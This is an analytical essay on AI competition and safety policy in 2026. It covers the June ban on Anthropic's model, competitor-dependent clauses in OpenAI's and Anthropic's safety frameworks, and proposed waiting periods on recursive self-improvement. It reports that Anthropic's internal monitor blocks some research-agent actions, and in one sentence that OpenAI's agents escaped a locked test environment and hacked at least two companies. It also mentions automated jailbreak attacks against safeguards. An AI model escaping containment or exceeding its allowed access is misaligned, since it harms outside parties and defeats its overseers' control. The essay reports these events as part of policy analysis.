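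The limited release gave OpenAI more time for testing. Outside testers were to spend two more weeks attacking the safeguards before the public launch (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that CAISI ran further tests and that OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July.

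OpenAI also reported using more than 700,000 GPU-hours for automated attacks against its own safeguards, equivalent to running 1,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 29 days. The company said it was now applying more compute to safety than before, but it gave no earlier figure for comparison. It explained the increase by saying that attackers change their tactics, so safeguards that stop only a fixed set of known attacks are not enough for a frontier model. It did not connect the increase with what had happened to Anthropic.

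Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports, citing a source, that OpenAI had been working with the administration on GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic's models went offline. On 2 June, ten days before the order that took them offline, Trump had signed an executive order calling for a voluntary system in which developers would show strong models to the government before release. OpenAI might have delayed its launch under that system even if Fable had never gone offline.

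### Other developers and their customers

Google, Microsoft and xAI had also agreed to more testing before the order. On 5 May, they accepted CAISI tests of their unreleased models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to allow government safety checks* (2026). The jailbreak scale is more plausibly a response by rivals, because it grew directly out of the dispute over Fable and because Google competes with Anthropic. However, the scale is still being drafted, and it probably requires little of Google.

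Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) lists new models released between 8 and 16 July by Anthropic's rivals OpenAI, Meta, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Fable stayed in first place on a revised version of the index, but its lead over the next-best model fell from four points to one. The 18-day ban explains little of this, since the companies must have done most of the work on these models before it began.

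Google, by contrast, missed its June target for Gemini 3.5 Pro. Outlook Business reports that Google wanted to improve the model's coding, and that its engineers were frustrated because they feared losing ground to OpenAI and Anthropic. The delay may therefore not be an example of strategic complements, even though it came just after the leader's models went offline.

Fable had been public for three days when it went offline, so customers had little time to come to depend on it. It also cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, which remained available. In July, after Fable returned, Opus 4.8 still accounted for 28 percent of what businesses using the payment company Ramp spent on Anthropic's models. The software developer Simon Willison, who quotes these figures, takes them as a sign that Fable's price made it less popular.

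OpenAI's annualised revenue rose by 35 percent during part of the third quarter, to over $40 billion, according to a Financial Times report that Willison also quotes. The report attributes the growth to the launch of GPT-5.6, which came after Fable was back. There is no count of customers who left Anthropic because of the ban.

The clearest competitive response came from Anthropic, after the ban. When GPT-5.6 turned out to be about as capable as Fable, Anthropic extended the period in which subscribers could use Fable within their normal plans, as Willison (2026) noted on 12 July. It had meant to end that period early because compute was short. Closer competition may therefore have taken compute from Anthropic's safety research as well as its capability research.

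### Relief, opportunity or fear

No source measures a change in rivals' safety effort between June and September 2026, whether in the staff or the compute that OpenAI, Google or any other rival gave to safety. The only evidence is the timing of events and the reasons people gave for them, which is more informative about some explanations than others.

If rivals had felt relief from competition, they might have used the time without Fable to test their own models more thoroughly. OpenAI did test for longer, but officials had asked it to hold its model back. The ban was also a poor test of relief because rivals in Gan's model know from the start that the restrained lab will stay restrained for the whole race. A week into the June 2026 ban, Fable still had no return date, according to Tauschek and Wong's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026), but both sides said they wanted it back soon. A company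 planning its safety work for the next year therefore had no good reason to assume that Anthropic would stay restrained.

The ban could instead have tempted rivals to rush out a release and take Anthropic's customers. OpenAI was best placed to do this, but the government held back OpenAI's strongest model until eight days after Fable's return. For part of the ban, the policy in effect restricted both leading developers, so the episode can't show what OpenAI would have done if it had been free to release its model.

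There is better evidence that companies feared being next. The day after the order, Axios quoted an official who said that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. The order named one company, but the official's statement made it work like a capability threshold, and OpenAI was the next to reach it. A source told Axios that the government had intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, later told Congress that companies now knew there were "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

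Altman seems to have drawn the same lesson. The day after OpenAI announced its public launch, he said on television that a company needs to be confident in its safety claims, "because otherwise the world is going to get uncomfortable very fast". Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) quotes the remark and describes the companies as needing to keep the government happy, with Fable's removal still fresh in their minds. The remark is suggestive, but he was talking about a model he was about to sell. OpenAI had also cooperated earlier, so it is hard to say how much the fear added.

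Fear of a ban also leads companies to work on whatever the government happens to check, which in June was mainly protection against hackers. Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan complain that the system had no published criteria and no right of appeal, which leaves room for favouritism. A company might then gain as much from good relations with officials as from a safer model. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the US approach volatile, and a rival that expects the policy to change again has less reason to respond to it with lasting investments in safety.

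The threat probably has less force abroad. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 entered the index in third place on 16 July, only three points behind Fable. US officials can restrict a Chinese developer's chip purchases, but they cannot take its model offline for customers in China by sending a letter.

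## Company safety rules that depend on what rivals do

The June ban left little evidence of how rivals choose their safety effort. The largest developers have published safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards a dangerous model needs. OpenAI and Anthropic also explain in theirs how a competitor's behaviour could change those safeguards. Such a clause is a best response the company has written down in advance. It is weaker evidence than conduct, because a company can rewrite its framework at any time.

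### OpenAI's right to loosen its safeguards

OpenAI added a clause about rivals to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust our requirements". It promises to confirm first that the risks have really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level, presumably than the rival's. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In May 2026, OpenAI wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, in a separate document on compliance with Californian and European law (OpenAI, 2026).

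Safeguards under this clause are strategic complements, but only downwards. If a rival's safeguards are weak, OpenAI may lower its own to just above that level, but it need not raise them when a rival's are stronger. The clause could not start a downward spiral on its own. If two developers both followed it, the safer one could lower its safeguards nearly to the other's level, but the other could not lower its own.

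How much the condition about overall risk restrains OpenAI depends on how the risks from different models combine. Suppose a rival's model has a 5 percent chance of leading to severe harm and OpenAI's has a 2 percent chance. If the two risks are independent, the combined chance is 6.9 percent. Letting OpenAI's risk rise to 4 percent would increase the combined chance to 8.8 percent, which the condition should rule out. But if the harm comes from attackers who always pick the least protected model, the chance is 5 percent either way, and OpenAI could loosen its safeguards almost to the rival's level. In Polborn's contest, too, only the loosest developer matters. The condition is therefore easier to defend for misuse by outsiders than for loss of control, where every careless developer adds its own risk.

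A cap affects the clause by changing when the first poorly protected release happens. Suppose three developers plan to release dangerous models in January, April and July, and the July developer follows OpenAI's rule. If only the April developer is careless, the July developer may loosen its safeguards from April. If the leader is the careful January developer, capping it does not change that date unless the April developer responds by releasing sooner. If the leader is the careless one, a cap that delays its release also delays any loosening. The safeguards of whichever firm releases first therefore matter beyond the danger of its own model, because other firms may lower theirs to the same level.

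### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

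Version 3.0 replaced that promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, gives the reasoning. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. It now separates the plans it expects to carry out whatever others do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not promise to follow alone.

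An appendix contains the promises that depend on competitors. Two of them concern delay and apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if the pace of AI progress doubles, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to produce further acceleration.

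| Anthropic's position once it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are close, with strong evidence that all of them can make such an argument | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
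| Competitors are close, and at least one cannot make such an argument | No promise to delay |

The promise in the top row ends if a cap removes Anthropic's lead. Suppose the company is six months ahead, regards a lead of more than two months as significant (the policy gives no figure), and needs five months to make its safety argument. If Anthropic stops advancing while its rival continues at the usual pace, the promise holds for four months. If a cap has already cut the lead by three months, it holds for only one. The leader behaves similarly in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, where its safety falls as its capability lead shrinks.

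The capped company has already had three extra months for safety work, however, so the total is still four months. But a cap need not require any safety work during those three months, whereas Anthropic has to work towards a strong safety argument during a promised pause. The months under the cap may also come before the highly capable model exists, when researchers have less to study.

Once the lead is gone, Anthropic's obligation depends on who has caught up. If every close competitor can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic has to match them, but a single careless competitor releases it from that promise. Capping a careless leader could therefore have the opposite effect to capping Anthropic. If the cap kept the careless developer away from the threshold, only careful ones might be left there, and Anthropic would again have to delay until it matched them.

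A deployment cap would weaken the promise less, because the lead is defined by who has *developed* a highly capable model. An order like the one in June 2026 doesn't change who has developed one, at least if it lasts only weeks.

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to adopt any clearly better safeguard that a competitor has introduced, if the cost is similar. It does not promise to delay a model to do so. A cap on another leading developer would affect how many such safeguards there are to adopt, just as it would affect how much safety research there is to borrow.

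The policy also has a counterpart to OpenAI's clause. Anthropic may go ahead with a model partly because other developers' models already pose similar dangers. If it does so when the industry-wide risk is high, it must report how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. When the comparison with competitors plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. If a cap allowed a careless rival to reach the frontier, Anthropic could make this argument more easily.

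Losing the lead would not affect the rest of the policy. Anthropic would still have to publish a risk report every three to six months and have outside experts review heavily redacted reports on highly capable models.

### Google DeepMind's minimum for the whole field

Google DeepMind first published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model without extra safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. With the second version, Google DeepMind (2025) recommended a minimum level of security for the whole field to apply at each capability level, and noted that some of its own practices might exceed that minimum.

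Rivals cannot learn from a recommended minimum how Google would respond to weaker security elsewhere, so they cannot derive a best response from it. If every developer met the minimum, a cap that changed which company leads would do less harm, because the new leader's models would be about as hard to steal as the old leader's. The April 2026 update added "tracked" capability levels in some domains. The same review describes the update as an improvement but criticizes the framework for still relying on the company's own judgment, with limited outside accountability.

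### Knowing who is ahead

Anthropic's promise to pause requires it to know whether its own models are highly capable, which has proved difficult. On 9 November 2026, the company judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold for automated research, and called that judgment uncertain. The next day, it stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this statement on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress.

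The evaluation group METR had access to private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July. METR calculated that the company's private figures implied progress had accelerated 1.97 times, just short of a doubling. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

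Judging a rival's models must be harder still. When METR's findings appeared in November 2026, Anthropic had three unreleased models that it had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. If its rivals are equally secretive, Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that none of them is close. The promise could then lapse while Anthropic is still well ahead, and a cap that narrowed the lead would make this more likely. A regulator that inspected every leading developer could provide that evidence.

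### What is known about safety effort

The clauses describe what companies might do. A regulator would need measurements of a rival's safety effort from before and after a cap to find out whether that effort changed.

The most direct figures come from Anthropic. Safety received 6 percent of its research compute in one week of July 2026, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports a share of about 12 percent for research driven by AI itself. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic calls the estimates conservative and points out that some safety research depends more on people than on chips. Regular figures from every developer could reveal a response to a cap, but these cover only one week at one company, and developers have no standard method that would make their figures comparable.

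The response might also be too small to notice. In the illustration based on Jensen and colleagues' model, the rival raised its safety compute by at most about 4 percent. That would lift a safety share of 6 percent to about 6.2 percent, an increase far smaller than the gap between Anthropic's two figures.

Anthropic has also published data on how it monitors the AI agents that do research and engineering for it. In August, about 30,000 of them were working at any one time on its main internal platform. A monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000, and a second system sent about 50 cases a week to human reviewers. These numbers are useful for judging one company's precautions but are a poor guide to changes in its effort, because they would grow with the number of agents even if the company became no more careful.

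Information about staffing is mostly anecdotal. In November 2026, Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to alignment and safety, according to a reader's comment about Amodei's essay, posted under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). If companies regularly published how many people work on safety, transfers like this could be an early sign of a response to a cap.

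Independent assessments are harder for a company to bias. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. With the same access to a rival of a capped leader, METR might detect whether the rival had sped up. But the interval is so wide that only a large change would be detectable, and benchmark scores reflect faster research only after it has produced better models. The estimate also measures only speed, so a rival could cut its safety research without changing the estimate.

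A response may show up sooner in the time a company spends on testing, because each release adds an observation and outside testers know how long they had. In April 2025, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. In 2026, GPT-5.6 instead got two extra weeks of outside testing, but the government was holding the model back at the time.

Shorter tests can be as strong as longer ones, however. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks in its safeguards against biological weapons. The goal was to match or beat everyone in its bug bounty programme combined, and Anthropic reached it almost three months early. A rival with a similar system could test faster and just as thoroughly, so a regulator would need to know what the tests covered as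 well as how long they took.

### Realism or permission to cut corners

Defenders of the clauses consider them realistic about competition. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive argued that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which an Anthropic author wrote in a personal capacity, notes that earlier versions of the policy had already warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. On this view, the old promise to pause was always weaker than it looked, and the company is now at least open about when the new one applies.

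Anthropic's conditions also partly resemble the pacing strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model. That strategy can keep a race slow if each firm learns soon enough what the other is doing, which is hard while developers keep their strongest models secret.

Critics see such rules as permission to cut corners. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew objections as soon as it appeared, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that the new framework "isn't much of a commitment". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that after Anthropic's rewrite, many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its word. He also asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic cannot.

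Another critic, Nathan Calvin, included the rewrite in a list of complaints about Anthropic, along with the company's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". In reply, Amodei listed sacrifices the company had made, such as delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Whoever is right, a company that believes it can't do safety from second place would have a strong reason to regain the lead after a cap, and could regard doing so as safety work.

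The critics' strongest point is that, under both frameworks, the company itself judges whether a rival has become dangerous or whether its own lead is still significant, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment and Anthropic's need for approval from its trust make abuse harder, but neither gives an outsider the final decision.

Anthropic has since done more than its clauses seem to require. In November 2026, it postponed initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei called the delay very substantial because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. With competitors that close, Anthropic could hardly have had the clear evidence of a lead that triggers its promise to pause. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the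 release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

The delay does not seem to have alarmed investors. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, though other news may have moved the price. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January. An extension would test the company's restraint more, because competitors would have longer to catch up.

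## Waiting periods before a stronger model builds the next

Anthropic can end its own delay whenever it is satisfied with its progress. On 30 November 2026, in the second part of his essay on pacing, Amodei asked for a law that would restrict his competitors too. The proposed law's most specific limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later models.

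### What the law would require

The waiting period targets *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI models to build better ones. Companies already do this in small ways, such as when a model writes code that filters training data. Amodei thinks a model may soon be able to build its successor, which would build the next one, without any person understanding the process. According to passages quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) adds that the proposal would probably make narrow exceptions for work on alignment, security and safety.

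The wait itself would not stop a company from selling the new model or buying chips. Under other parts of the proposal, companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public were unacceptable.

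These duties would fall on every frontier company in the United States. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote Amodei's reason: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." The law's definition of a stronger model would determine whether the wait restricted rivals as much as the leader. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for any model that advances the frontier, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. If a law used that wording and measured the frontier across the industry, a rival that only matched the leader's model would not have to wait. If it set a fixed capability threshold instead, every company would have to wait when it crossed the threshold.

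Two earlier statements from 2026 would not require anyone to wait. In the July letter, AI company employees ask for an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) explains that the tools are for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. OpenAI endorsed the letter but expected the need to arise "at some point in the future", according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. A week before the letter appeared, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)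 reports that Altman said this had forced OpenAI to pause its own training.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, when six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary, nonbinding commitment, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. Amodei credits the accord with advocating outside evaluators across the industry. But it sets no limit on speed, so a company could comply and still build stronger models as fast as its chips allowed.

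### How a three-month wait changes a lead

Suppose the leader's new model crosses the threshold on 1 January and the wait lasts three months. For simplicity, assume neither firm makes progress towards a successor until it is allowed to use its new model.

| Rival crosses the threshold | Who must wait | Leader may build from | Rival may build from | Leader's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May | Every firm | 1 April | 1 August | 4 months ahead |
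| 1 May | Only the first firm | 1 April | 1 May | 1 month ahead |
| 1 March | Every firm | 1 April | 1 June | 2 months ahead |
| 1 March | Only the first firm | 1 April | 1 March | 1 month behind |

If every firm waits three months, the lead doesn't change. If only the first firm waits, a four-month lead shrinks to one month and a two-month lead becomes a one-month deficit. A leader exactly three months ahead would end up level with its rival, which is the most dangerous position in Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race. A rule for the first firm alone would also reward coming second, because a firm that crossed the threshold a day after its competitor would escape the wait. Both firms might therefore stop just short of the threshold or cross it secretly.

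Making every developer wait avoids these problems, but it does not relieve the pressure to hurry. A rival that reaches the threshold a month sooner also finishes waiting a month sooner, so it gains as much from hurrying as before. It has no new reason to spend more on safety unless the rule includes one. The common rule in Gan's three-lab race does relieve the pressure to hurry, because it limits speed itself.

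The example overstates the delay from a single wait, since a real company would keep doing research with its older model. But delays build up if the rule covers every improvement, because slower research also postpones the models that would have sped up later research. By the equations in Gan's model of the takeoff period, a lab that could use only models at least three months old would reach the midpoint of the capability range about two months late and the end about three and a half months late. If only the leader faced that rule, a four-month lead would be almost gone by the end.

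Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, gets similar figures from the project's model. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Gan calibrated his model to the project's judgments.

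Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept up throughout, would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks. Lifland estimates that the six-week postponement of the company's next training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Lifland would like a longer wait and that Representative Greg Casar wants to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control.

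### Turning the wait into safety work

A waiting period delays a company whether or not it uses the time for safety. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* illustrates how much that use matters when capability research stops completely. In its scenario, half the normal growth in safety knowledge needs no dedicated compute, since a lab also learns from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety research's share of compute. The last column of the table applies the paper's equations to a three-month stop.

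| Use of compute during the stop | Speed of safety learning | Danger removed from later models |
|---|---|---|
| Everything serves customers | 0.5 times the usual | 12% |
| Safety keeps its usual 5% | The usual | 23% |
| Safety also gets the 50% from capability research | 2.16 times the usual | 43% |
| Everything goes to safety | 2.74 times the usual | 51% |

Even in the last row, safety research halves the danger only once. Keeping the risk from the scenario's strongest model below about 1.6 percent a month per company would require nearly six halvings. These figures depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

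Amodei's waiting period would exempt safety work, so safety researchers could use a new model two or three months before their colleagues could use it for capabilities. Because safety researchers would have the better model, a company might move some staff and chips to safety research during the wait. The waiting period would not free any compute by itself, since capability researchers could carry on with the older model.

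A company would have a stronger incentive to put effort into safety if it had to finish required safety work before the wait could end. Suppose the work takes 12,000 staff-days and the company assigns 100 people, who need 120 days to finish it. If the wait ends after 90 days regardless, the company can leave a quarter of the work undone. If the wait ends only when both 90 days have passed and the work is complete, the company can save 30 days by adding 34 people. The extra safety effort then helps it compete, but adding more people would not shorten the wait further. The amount of required work therefore determines how much effort the rule produces.

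A company in this position would also look for the easiest way to complete the list, so someone outside it has to judge the results. Amodei proposes something similar, in which a qualified agency would set safety and security requirements for each capability threshold and block models that did not meet them, according to Hot Air. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies prove their safeguards before crossing the next threshold, VandeHei and Allen report. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports required risk reports and tests but doubts that a determined company would find them hard to game.

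Anthropic's delay of its next training run shows the sort of work that could go on the list. Amodei said the delay helped the company move people to security and monitoring and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. It is hard to tell from the count how serious the issues were, or how many the company would have fixed without the delay.

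### Compute that accumulates during a wait

A company can use the chips it buys during a wait as soon as the wait is over. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a lab has 41 percent more after three months. If a lab stopped capability research for the first three months of the takeoff period and then returned to its usual research share, the equations in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* imply that it would finish only about 1.1 months late. The extra chips would make up for the rest of the lost time.

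To preserve the whole delay, a regulator would also have to limit capability research after the wait. Gan shows that a lab can follow exactly its original path, only later, by using a smaller share of its larger stock of compute. After a three-month wait, the lab would need about 35 percent of its compute for capability research instead of 50. If the freed 15 percent went to safety, the safety share would rise from 5 to about 20 percent, and safety knowledge would grow about one and a half times as fast as usual. After a one-year wait, the lab would need only 12.5 percent for capability research.

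The regulator could instead bar the company from buying chips during the wait. That would also keep it from catching up, but would leave less compute for safety. If only the leader had to wait, its rivals could buy the chips.

Growing compute also puts a time limit on agreements between countries. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan considers a leader and a follower that both pause, with the follower six months behind. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret research to reach the leader's level. After a year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because it would have more chips. A single three-month wait would shorten this catch-up time by roughly a month.

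The less time a country has to respond to a secret advance, the more monitoring it takes to deter one. In Gan's example, once the pause has lasted 18.9 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than either country gains from cooperating. Cooperation can last until month 25.5 if both countries also do the same amount of safety research and can verify it, because they then have more to gain from the pause and less reason to break it.

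### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit large companies and keep smaller ones out. He argues that its requirements create "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but makers of small custom models cannot, according to VandeHei and Allen. In August he had warned that models would queue for approval at a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) raised a related concern in September, pointing out that the company asking for a slowdown was winning the race.

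Amodei replies that the regulation he supports applies entirely or mainly to frontier companies. A critic quoted by Hot Air disputes this. Draft legislation that Anthropic circulated in Congress defined frontier models as those trained with at least 10^25 operations, about a hundredth of what the largest models now use. Laws in California and New York set the threshold ten times higher. A low threshold would support Sacks's complaint about the cost of testing. The threshold matters less for the waiting period, which would apply only to models with significantly greater capabilities.

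The wait could still protect the leader from its closest competitors. If every firm waits, a challenger two months behind stays two months behind, whereas if only the leader waited, the challenger would move ahead. Anthropic therefore has a commercial interest in the common rule. But in the race models where a narrow lead is dangerous, keeping the gap open is also a safety reason to prefer that rule, so Anthropic's interest does not show that the rule is bad.

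### Developers outside the rule

American law would not make a Chinese developer wait. Hot Air, which is hostile to Anthropic, notes that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index in November. Against such a rival, even a rule that binds every American company works like a rule that makes only the leader wait. The effect could be worse if the leader sold its new model during the wait and a developer outside the rule used that model for research.

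Amodei proposes to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while seeking its cooperation on safety. These aims may conflict. China has voiced concern that American calls for a slowdown are a coordinated effort to stop it catching up, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026). Lifland thinks that getting risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an international agreement.

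A leader might be able to wait briefly without losing its lead. In Gan's calibration, copying the leader's methods accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress at first but less as the gap closes, so a leader that stopped would stay ahead for about 12 months. Lifland's estimated delay of up to five months is much shorter.

Even if the leader stays ahead, the world may not be safer. Gan finds that making the leader do its research with older models lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the chance that one of the two countries causes one, if the follower keeps racing. The rule slows the leader mostly late in the takeoff period, so the follower can catch up when AI is already very capable. Gan also assumes that the follower gains safety knowledge only half as fast as the leader does at full speed. Requiring minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety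 would spread the delay more evenly.

### Progress that outsiders cannot see

A company could also break the rule secretly. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule for its delayed training run or will see the run begin. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work and is exempt from its 14-day wait. A method for making a model follow instructions more reliably, for instance, could count as either safety or capability research.

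Amodei proposes embedded evaluators as a remedy, and they would also shorten the hidden period that makes restraint fragile in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit them. Mowshowitz writes that the companies are not giving evaluators the same access as employees, partly to protect their intellectual property.

Evaluators would have to work quickly to catch a violation during a short wait. In Gan's agreement between countries, monitoring can deter a secret advance at the start of the pause even if it takes an average of 31 months to discover one, because the follower needs 12 months to catch up and a 32 percent risk of discovery in that time makes cheating unattractive. The same monitoring would have only a 9 percent chance of discovering a violation within a three-month wait. A domestic regulator could compensate by punishing violations discovered later, which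 is harder to do to a rival country.

Inspectors could also concentrate on which model each capability project uses. They could learn much of this from computer logs, provided the company cannot alter them. A ceiling on risk would be harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to estimate the risk.
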